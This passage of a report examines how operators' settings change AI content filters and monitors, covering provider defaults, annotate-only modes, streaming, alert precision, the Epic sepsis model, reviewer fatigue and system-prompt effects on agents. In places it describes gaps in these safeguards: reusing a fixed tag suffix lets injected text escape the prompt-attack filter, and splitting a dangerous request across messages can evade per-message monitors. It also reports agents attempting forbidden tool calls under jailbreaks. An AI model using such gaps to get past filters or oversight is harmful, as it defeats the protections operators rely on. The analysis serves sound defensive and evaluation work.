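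Filters also differ in what they measure. The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, in the version of October 2026, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but the second describes something worse. In Google's service for businesses, requests sent by software use both probability and severity by default, while the settings page in the web console uses probability alone, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* as of June 2026. A text with low probability and high severity could therefore pass a filter tested in the console but be blocked at the same threshold in the live product. The reverse could happen if the live product uses the console's method and the test did not.

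### A default that changes with the model

Google lets operators set a threshold for each category of harm. In October 2026 the adjustable categories were harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (messages designed to get around the safety filters). If the operator leaves a category unset, the Gemini API uses the default, which is off for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

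Earlier models had different defaults. In Google's November 2025 version, a category left unset was treated as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others, except for a category for election-related queries, which had its own rules. "Block some" stops content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe.

Suppose the furniture shop built its chatbot on one of the older models and never set a threshold, so the filter blocked medium and above by default. Two years later, a developer switches to a current model to get better answers, changing only the model's name in the code. This turns the adjustable filters off, but the API still accepts requests and the chatbot still answers. A colleague who reviews the change sees nothing about safety in it, because the code never contained any safety settings.

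Google attributes this default to "the model's inherent safety" and says the model's default behaviour covers most uses. If the newer model refuses nearly everything that the filter used to catch, the filter would add little protection and would occasionally block a customer unnecessarily. The shop might even be safer after the change, but it now has one layer of protection instead of the two it tested. The remaining layer also depends partly on the shop's system prompt, which can change how the model behaves.

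Operators cannot turn off some of Google's protections. The Gemini API always blocks content that endangers children, and Google Cloud lists fixed filters against child sexual abuse material and certain sensitive personal information. These prevent some of the worst outcomes, but they would not block hate speech for a shop that lost its hate speech filter.

Writing the thresholds into the code would protect the shop from a changed default, but the filter itself could still change when the shop upgrades its model. Google Cloud does not update the filter for a model it has already released, though it may supply a different one with the next model. The shop could then keep "Block some" while a new classifier determines what counts as medium.

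The documentation does not always make the default clear. Google Cloud's June 2026 page lists the filter as off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but its instructions for sending a request directly list blocking from medium upwards as the default. A developer who read only those instructions could leave the setting out, believing the filter was on.

### Blocking or only labelling

Azure's *annotate only* mode runs the classifiers and returns their ratings with the answer, but blocks nothing. For the four main harm categories, an operator needs Microsoft's approval to use this mode or switch the filter off. In December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. An operator that signed up that month therefore could not have made the most damaging change, disabling blocking for these categories, on an Azure OpenAI model.

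The approval rule does not cover *Prompt Shields*, Azure's filters against attempts to manipulate the model. Any customer can switch them off or set them to annotate. In June 2026 Microsoft suggested moving from blocking to annotating when a shield flags too many harmless messages. In that mode the shield no longer blocks harmless messages, but it no longer blocks attacks either. Each flagged message comes back with the values "detected: true" and "filtered: false", and the model answers it as usual.

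Bedrock offers the same choice under the name "Detect (no action)". Google Cloud has two settings that let everything through, "Block none" and off, but only "Block none" returns scores. Those scores can help someone find out later what the filter would have caught. Google restricts access to "Block none", so some operators may not be able to collect scores without blocking.

Labelling without blocking can be useful. The shop could run a new filter in this mode for two weeks, look at what it flags and then start blocking. It could also write software that uses the labels to withhold answers, which may work just as well as the provider's blocking. The mode fails as a safeguard when nobody builds that software, or when the two weeks end and nobody turns on blocking.

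### Text that the filter never checks

A model often reads text that the user did not write, such as web pages, emails and uploaded files. Someone can hide instructions in that text, such as a command in a product review to hand out a discount code. Azure has a shield against these document attacks, but it was off by default in the December 2025 version. The June 2026 table of default protections lists the shield against users' own attacks but not one against document attacks.

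Switching on the shield is not enough to protect documents. Microsoft also tells operators to put special markers around each document, so that the safety system can tell it apart from the user's message, and to convert certain characters so that the system can process the text. If the shop switches on the shield but its software pastes reviews into the request without the markers, the settings page shows that the shield is on even though the reviews are not protected. Another feature, *Spotlighting*, encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. It is also off by default, and the encoding makes documents longer, which can raise costs.

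Bedrock's filter against prompt attacks has a similar requirement. On the InvokeModel and InvokeModelWithResponseStream calls, the developer must mark the user's text with tags. The filter checks only the tagged text, so without tags it does not check for prompt attacks at all. AWS explains the reason with a bank's chatbot. The developer's instruction might begin "You are banking assistant", and an attacker's message might begin "You are a chemistry expert". The two look alike, so the tags are needed to show which one came from the user.

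Bedrock's other filters check the whole request when it has no tags, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, so the fault is hard to notice. A developer at the shop might test the guardrail (AWS's term for a set of filters) by sending a hateful message. The guardrail would block it, and the developer would reasonably conclude that it is connected, even though every prompt attack still goes through.

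Tags can also fail when the developer does add them. Each tag ends in a suffix that the developer chooses, and AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix stays the same, a user who learns it can type the closing tag mid-message and write the attack after it, where no filter applies. A third call, Converse, uses a separate field instead of these tags to mark text, so a developer who switches to it has to mark the text again.

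Agents have more places where text can pass unchecked. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a violence filter on users' messages and final answers but no control on its tools, so Azure does not scan the text the agent sends to a tool or the text the tool returns. Some controls that were still in preview in June 2026 had no effect on agents, even though an operator could include them in a guardrail and assign that guardrail to an agent.

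A gateway can also leave some text unchecked. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway component that by default sends only the user's input to Bedrock's guardrails. The model's answers reach the customer without a check unless the operator changes the setting.

No filter setting fixes gaps in language coverage. Microsoft specifically trained and tested its four harm classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages, but the quality varies, and it tells operators to do their own tests.

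### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. The output filter therefore cannot check the full answer before the user starts reading it. The providers offer two solutions.

In synchronous mode, the filter checks each piece of the answer before releasing it, so the customer waits slightly longer and sees the text arrive in chunks. In asynchronous mode, the customer receives the text immediately while the filter checks it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the rest of the answer, but the customer has already seen the first part. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* lists synchronous mode as the default and says that Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode.

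Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. That is around 170 English words, at roughly six characters per word, which is enough for a short set of dangerous instructions. Microsoft recommends that operators add software to remove the text after the signal arrives, but the customer may already have read or copied it.

In November 2023, Microsoft required customers to apply for approval to use asynchronous mode, and limited it to trusted customers with certain uses (Microsoft, 2023). It later opened the mode to all customers, so an auditor can no longer assume, as one could in 2023, that an ordinary customer is running the slower, safer mode.

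Developers have a reason to switch to the asynchronous filter, because they notice a slow chatbot every time they use it but may never see it produce a harmful answer. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for people who build chatbots, lists the asynchronous filter as a user-reported fix for slow, jerky text. OpenAI states the tradeoff more directly in *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation for its own guardrails library. The library waits for every check to finish by default, and OpenAI describes the streaming option as "Fast but Less Safe".

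An operator can also change how much text the filter checks at a time. For Bedrock agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A larger interval means fewer checks, each on a longer piece of text.

A tester can easily miss the difference between the modes. If they record only whether the filter flagged the answer, both modes could get the same score. To see the difference, they would have to record what appeared on the customer's screen.

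### Four kinds of fault

These settings can go wrong in four ways. With a *wrong value*, the operator uses a different threshold from the one tested. With a *wrong action*, the filter detects the harm but does not stop it in time. With *missing coverage*, the operator has not set the filter to check some of the text. With a *missing connection*, the filter is on, but the text does not reach it in the form it needs.

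| Fault | Examples | What the operator notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Azure threshold moved from medium to high; Gemini category left unset when the model changes | Fewer blocked messages |
| Wrong action | Annotate only; Detect (no action); asynchronous streaming | Labels in the data, or a stop signal after the text has appeared |
| Missing coverage | Document shield off; agent's tools unchecked; gateway checks input only | Usually nothing |
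| Missing connection | Bedrock text without tags; Azure documents without markers; call through an unfiltered API; name of a filter that does not exist | An error for the non-existent name, usually nothing for the rest |

The providers describe an error message for only one fault in the table, the non-existent filter name. In the other cases the software sends a valid request and gets a valid answer. A working filter causes more errors than a broken one. When the Gemini API blocks a message, the request fails with an error code, which a developer may have to write extra code to handle. If those errors stop after an upgrade, the shop's staff are more likely to welcome the change than to investigate it.

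The filter's labels make a wrong action easier to discover than missing coverage. Someone can find a wrong action in minutes by searching the shop's logs for messages that the filter detected but did not block. This kind of search won't find document attacks that the filter never examined, because the logs contain no rating for them.

The number of blocked messages can also fall for reasons outside the operator's settings. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, an engineer at LG Electronics reported that Azure had begun to let through messages it used to block as high-severity violence, although the engineer's team had not changed its filter. The messages were requests in Korean for news about IT and about Yemen, so the new, lower ratings were probably more accurate. A Microsoft moderator supplied filter settings that blocked the prompts, and closed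 the case without saying whether the classifier had changed. The engineer had also asked how to see the filter's change history, which would have helped to distinguish a fault in the settings from an update by the provider.

### What tests at different settings have found

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three large cloud platforms, which it did not name. It comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells products for protecting AI systems. The researchers finished the tests before March 10, 2025. They ran the same model on all three platforms and switched on every relevant filter at its strictest setting. They then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious prompts selected because they had defeated models before.

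| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (92%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

The "strictest" setting evidently differs greatly between platforms. Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless prompts Platform 3 blocked, 95 were questions about mathematics. Few shops would keep a setting that might block customers' questions about whether furniture fits through a door, and the test does not show how much protection would remain after they loosened it. How useful a given error rate is also depends on what share of messages are harmful.

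The output filters caught at most two harmful answers on any platform. Unit 42 points out that the model often refused the malicious prompts itself, which left the filter nothing to block. These low counts therefore reflect how rarely the output filter was needed more than how well it works.

A better test changes one setting and keeps the classifier the same. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) provides results that allow this comparison for Qwen3Guard, a filter with a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful content that a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The results for the largest version of Qwen3Guard on English prompts include the following.

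| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all six sets | 83.9 | 84.3 |

The loose mode scores 14 points better than the strict mode on ToxicChat, and the strict mode scores 15 points better on Aegis, though the two seem to differ little on average. Wang and Li attribute such differences partly to test sets that define unsafe content inconsistently. An operator's definition may likewise differ from the provider's. A provider could truthfully publish the score for either mode, and an operator using the other mode would get quite a different result. Wang and Li have a reason to emphasise this weakness because they developed a competing filter, but the comparison between the two modes does not involve their own product.

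Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared guardrails from Azure, Bedrock, OpenAI and others, and found that stronger security often made the product less usable. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose guardrails were in the comparison. Their finding fits Unit 42's results for Platform 3, although the results for Platform 2 show that the loss of usability can be small.

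A chatbot that looks up documents and adds them to its requests, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), needs another kind of test. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests whether a guardrail changes its verdict on the same request or answer when harmless retrieved documents accompany it. The share of verdicts that change is the *flip rate*. If documents changed 60 verdicts out of 1,000, the flip rate would be 6%. The flip rate does not measure whether the changes helped. If 50 verdicts went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by four percentage points. The furniture shop adds its returns policy to customers' questions, so a provider's score on bare questions would not measure how well the filter handles the requests it actually receives.

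None of these tests measured how often operators change the defaults, or how often they keep a default after it changes. The troubleshooting advice on slow streaming shows why a developer would switch to asynchronous mode, but not how many have done so.

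## Why does the same monitor perform differently at another threshold or base rate?

A monitor can run with the settings its provider tested and still raise alerts that are almost all false. Harmful messages are usually much rarer in live traffic than in a test set, so false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. An operator can compensate by changing the threshold, but the best threshold depends partly on how many alerts its staff can read.

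### From the test set to live traffic

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful messages that a monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless messages that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct. It depends on both of these rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all messages that are in fact harmful:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

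The top of the fraction is the correct alerts and the bottom is all alerts, both as a share of total messages.

A hypothetical monitor detects 90% of harmful messages and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. The provider tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. It raises 900 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so its precision is 900/910, or 98.9%.

An operator then runs the monitor on a chat service that receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful messages. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Precision is now 90/10,089, or 0.9%, and a reviewer has to read about 112 alerts to find one harmful message.

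| Base rate | Correct alerts per million messages | False alarms per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

As harm becomes rarer, the correct alerts nearly disappear while the number of false alarms barely changes.

The provider had a good reason to use a test set that was half harmful. A random sample of 2,000 live messages would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average, far too few to measure a detection rate. But the precision measured on that test set does not apply to live traffic.

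### A threshold for the people who read the alerts

If the operator's reviewers can read 500 alerts a day and choose them at random from the 10,089, they will see four or five harmful messages. More than 95% of harmful messages therefore go unreviewed, even though the monitor detects 90% of them.

The operator now raises the threshold. The monitor then detects only 60% of harmful messages, but its false-alarm rate falls to 0.05%. It produces 60 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Reviewers who read 500 of these roughly 560 alerts see about 54 harmful messages, twelve times as many as before.

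On the provider's test set, where half the examples are harmful, the lower threshold has an F1 score (which combines detection and precision) of 0.94, against 0.75 for the higher one. A provider that chose its default by this score would have picked the lower threshold, which is the worse choice for this operator.

Which threshold is better depends on how many alerts the reviewers can read:

| Alerts read per day | Harmful messages seen at the lower threshold | Harmful messages seen at the higher threshold |
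|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 | about 11 |
| 500 | 4 or 5 | about 54 |
| 2,000 | about 18 | 60 |
| about 6,700 | 60 | 60 |
| all of them | 90 | 60 |

The lower threshold is better only if the reviewers can read more than about 6,700 alerts a day. Review capacity is therefore part of the configuration, as the threshold is. If a provider's pilot had enough staff to read every alert, an operator that uses the same threshold with two part-time reviewers is not running the measure that was tested.

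Reading the alerts from the highest score down would give about the same result as raising the threshold, because the 560 highest-scoring alerts are the ones that pass the stricter setting. This works only if reviewers can see the monitor's scores. Unlike raising the threshold, it also keeps the lower-scoring alerts on file for anyone who later investigates an incident.

At the higher threshold, the monitor misses 40 harmful messages a day instead of 10. These may include some of the worst, if people planning serious harm word their requests carefully. An operator worried about this could keep a low threshold for a few severe categories and a higher one for the rest.

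These calculations assume that the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in live traffic as in the test. Evidence from hospitals suggests that they often differ.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert, and a lower threshold produces more alerts (MedCity News, 2021). A doctor or nurse then decides what to do, so the model is a monitor rather than a filter.

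Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. In internal documents, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An independent check found much worse performance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552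 patients with sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of the flagged patients, and only 183 of the 843 with sepsis, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that a threshold of 6 was relatively low, Fierce Healthcare reported. The company said this would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher threshold. It also said the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model.

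The first part of this reply is weak. The threshold was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of cases and would have missed more. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Tuning is a better argument if it means refitting the model to local patients, which can change the AUC.

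Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, offered another explanation in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Including those scores makes a model look better because it gets credit for detecting cases a doctor has already noticed. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. If he is right, much of the gap came from what the developer's test measured, and changing the threshold at Michigan could not have closed it.

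The 2021 result describes version 1 of the model. Epic released version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

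### The same score in different hospitals

To compare the four health systems, the 2026 study set each one's threshold at the score where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. That score was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The table also includes two other evaluations. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied version 2 at three hospitals near Boston.

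| Site and version | Source | Threshold | Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, version 1 | Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 6 | 7% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Houston, version 1 | Ostermayer and colleagues | 6 | 2.6% | 14.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Michigan, version 2 | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 14 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon, version 2 | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 29 | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
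| Emory, version 2 | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 37 | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, version 2 | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 35 | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Boston, version 2 | Tuttle and colleagues | 25 | 3.3% | 62% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Each of the four systems had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 30 could mean a different risk from one system to another. A threshold is therefore useful only for the model version and population it was chosen for.

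The 60% also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the 2026 study left out patients whose sepsis began in that period. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

Unlike in the invented example, a lower base rate did not mean lower precision at the hospitals. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alerts were more precise because the false-alarm rate was 4% instead of 17%. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar result when they compared age groups at a single threshold. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of hospitalisations in the youngest group and 7.0% in the oldest, but precision was 22.9% in the youngest group and 13.7% in the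 oldest. The model raised false alarms for under 1% of the youngest patients without sepsis and 32% of the oldest.

The likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis resemble patients with it. An earlier study of version 1, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, supports this. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A monitor for chatbots could have the same problem. A service for security researchers may get more harmful requests than a furniture shop's website, but its harmless requests will also look much more like the harmful ones. If the false-alarm rate changes with the base rate, an operator can't predict precision from the base rate alone.

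Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In Houston it was 7.6% if sepsis had to begin within six hours of the alert, and 31.4% if sepsis at any point in the encounter counted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also found that the precision of a locally trained model varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Half of the Houston alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, so they had little practical value by either measure.

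Counting by patient or by score makes a similar difference. Tuttle and colleagues first counted by patient, checking whether the model ever flagged each one before sepsis began, and found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as a clinician would see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A buyer who saw only the first figures would underestimate how many false alerts clinicians would have to handle.

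Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce that work. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues recommends muting but warns that it does not make the alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert and found that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute suppresses the alert that would have come in time. This was one simulation in one hospital network, using a version of the model that had not been adjusted to local patients, so other hospitals may lose less. But it shows that a setting outside the model, meant only to make the alerts bearable, can remove most of their value.

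### Reviewers who stop looking

So far, the reviewers in the invented example have recognised every harmful message they read. Real reviewers miss some and ignore others, especially after a long run of false alarms, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. Staff at one hospital estimated in an interview with CAP Today, a laboratory trade magazine, that people responded to 50 to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes.

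Recent data on AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some use a setting that turns off all the requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of the requests. By August 2026, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

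A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the same point about human review in general, that approvals without changes may reflect either a good system or a review that is only a formality. To tell these apart, someone has to include commands that a reviewer should reject and count how many are approved.

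In such a test run by Anthropic, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is fairly strong evidence of fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain why testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. They may not have recognised the danger, or may have been used to approving requests before the test began, and shorter shifts would not fix either problem.

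Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully but approve single commands without much reading. That seems plausible, since plans are easier to understand than commands and come up less often. But people may also reject a plan because they want something else built, so the rejection rates for plans and commands do not measure the same kind of attention.

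Anthropic's solution was to let a classifier judge the commands. In the same test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026 (Hightower, 2026), but Hyrax notes that it stayed optional for large enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Two companies with the same product may therefore have different safeguards even if neither has changed a setting. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which it says helps business users finish about 25% more pieces of work. The 89% detection rate does not measure how often the classifier stops harmless commands. If dangerous commands are rare, nearly all its interruptions could still be false alarms, which would give users a reason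 to switch it off.

The number of harmful messages that reviewers actually catch is a product of four terms: the number of harmful messages, the detection rate, the share of alerts that reviewers read, and the share of harmful messages that they recognise when they read them. If the reviewers in the invented example recognise half, the higher threshold gives

100 × 0.60 × (500/560) × 0.50 ≈ 27

and the lower threshold gives about two. The real difference may be larger, because someone who finds a harmful message in every ninth alert has more reason to stay attentive than someone who finds one in 112.

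Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where reviewers are formally in charge but lack the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. They recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, and suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many deliberately planted errors they find. Their perspective paper has no new data, so it does not show how much these steps would help. An operator could start by calculating how much time review would take. Reading 500 alerts a day at two minutes each takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs.

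### When the monitor keeps no records

Some customers ask AI providers for *zero data retention*, often because they handle health records, financial data or business secrets. Under this arrangement, the provider does not store the customer's messages or the model's answers after processing them. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold API content for up to 30 days by default, and a customer needs OpenAI's approval for an exemption.

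A monitor can be more precise when it combines alerts from the same account, but an exemption can stop it from doing so. Suppose the million daily messages in the example come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, and ten of those accounts send all 100 harmful messages. The operator keeps the lower threshold but now flags only accounts that raise at least three alerts in a day. This almost certainly catches all ten harmful accounts. An innocent account has about a 0.011% chance of three or more false alarms in ten messages, so the monitor also flags about 11 innocent accounts. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 47% with the same classifier.

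The real improvement would probably be smaller, because false alarms cluster in particular accounts. A crime novelist, for example, may set off the monitor repeatedly. The calculation requires only a count of alerts for each account, which a provider could keep without storing the messages.

Retaining message content matters when no single message looks harmful. Someone might ask for a dangerous procedure in ten innocuous steps, each of which scores below any sensible threshold. A monitor could detect the procedure from all ten messages together, but not if it discards each one after scoring it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several. The same provider's monitor can therefore detect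 less for these customers, even at an identical threshold.

Anthropic decided to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models. It considers this essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also reports. That makes its stated reason more believable, though it does not show how many attacks the records would reveal.

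OpenAI kept zero retention and announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start rolling out in September 2026. Automated software would look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage to which only the customer held the keys. OpenAI would see the category and severity of an alert but not the messages.

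If this works as described, it would let the monitor combine evidence again. It would also move much of the review to the customer, because OpenAI's staff could not read a flagged conversation unless the customer chose to share it. A bank with a security team might review these conversations well, perhaps better than OpenAI, since it knows its own users. A small operator would have to find someone to read the alerts and give that person enough time.

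## How far does an operator's setup change a model's own safety behaviour?

If a filter misses a harmful request and nobody reads the monitor's alert, the model itself may still refuse. Providers train models to do this, and operators have no setting that turns it off, but their other choices still affect it. In a February 2026 test, one model's rate of avoiding forbidden actions changed by 57 percentage points when testers replaced three sentences of its system prompt with three others. Tools, language, further training and compression can also change how a model handles harmful requests. The size and even the direction of the change vary between models, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

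### Why a refusal depends on what surrounds the request

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, using all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. That text includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the start of its own answer. Safety training makes a refusal more likely after a harmful request, but it does not add a separate rule that applies regardless of the rest of the text.

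An operator can affect refusals by changing the text around the request, how the software picks from the likely tokens, or the model's *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows that supplying the first few words of an answer can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, almost never complied with a set of harmful requests when it wrote the whole answer itself. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model then produced harmful content in 18% of cases, according to an automated judge that tended to miss harm. Developers sometimes write the start of a model's answer to get a particular format. A neutral opening would probably do less damage than Kaya's, which came from a copy of the model edited to stop it refusing.

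A long conversation could weaken refusals in a similar way, because the model's earlier helpful answers are part of the text it continues. This is plausible but poorly tested, because Kaya's experiments and the main studies of system prompts, languages and sampling settings below all begin with a single request from the user rather than a long conversation.

### Three system prompts and a forbidden tool call

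Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as tool-using agents. They built simulated workplaces in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each had four or five mock tools for tasks such as querying clinical data or exporting a document. In seven scenarios per domain, a user asked for something forbidden, and five of these used a known jailbreak technique. In two more, the request was legitimate. After removing duplicates and errors, they had 17,420 runs, of which 13,533 involved forbidden requests.

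Every scenario ran with three versions of the system prompt. The neutral version described the model's role and told it to use the available tools to help the user. The safety version added instructions to check that each action was authorised and not to access sensitive personal data without permission. The tool-encouraging version instead added "Always call the relevant tools first to gather information before responding" and two more sentences to the same effect.

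A program counted the forbidden calls using fixed rules. In most domains, any call to a tool that reached sensitive data was forbidden, and the model could read in the tool's description that the data was sensitive. In pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, the program also checked what the model asked for, so a request for patient records counted but a request for a summary of side effects did not. An attempt counted even if other software blocked it.

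The table gives the percentage of runs on forbidden requests in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
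| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The safety prompt helped all six models. This is strong evidence that the wording matters, because the rest of the setup stayed the same and the differences are far larger than chance would produce. It is weaker evidence about safety prompts in general, since each condition used only one wording. The safety prompt also nearly stated the rule that the program enforced, so an operator whose prompt says only to "be responsible" might see much less improvement.

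DeepSeek appeared safer when the prompt encouraged it to use tools because it used them less. The share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and a run without tool calls cannot contain a forbidden one. Claude's lead under the neutral prompt has a similar cause, since it called no tool in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

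Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage was mainly tool avoidance. But not using a tool may be the right response to a forbidden request, and counting only runs with a tool call leaves out those successes. One would have to check how often Claude uses tools for permitted requests to tell whether it is being cautious or is generally reluctant to use them.

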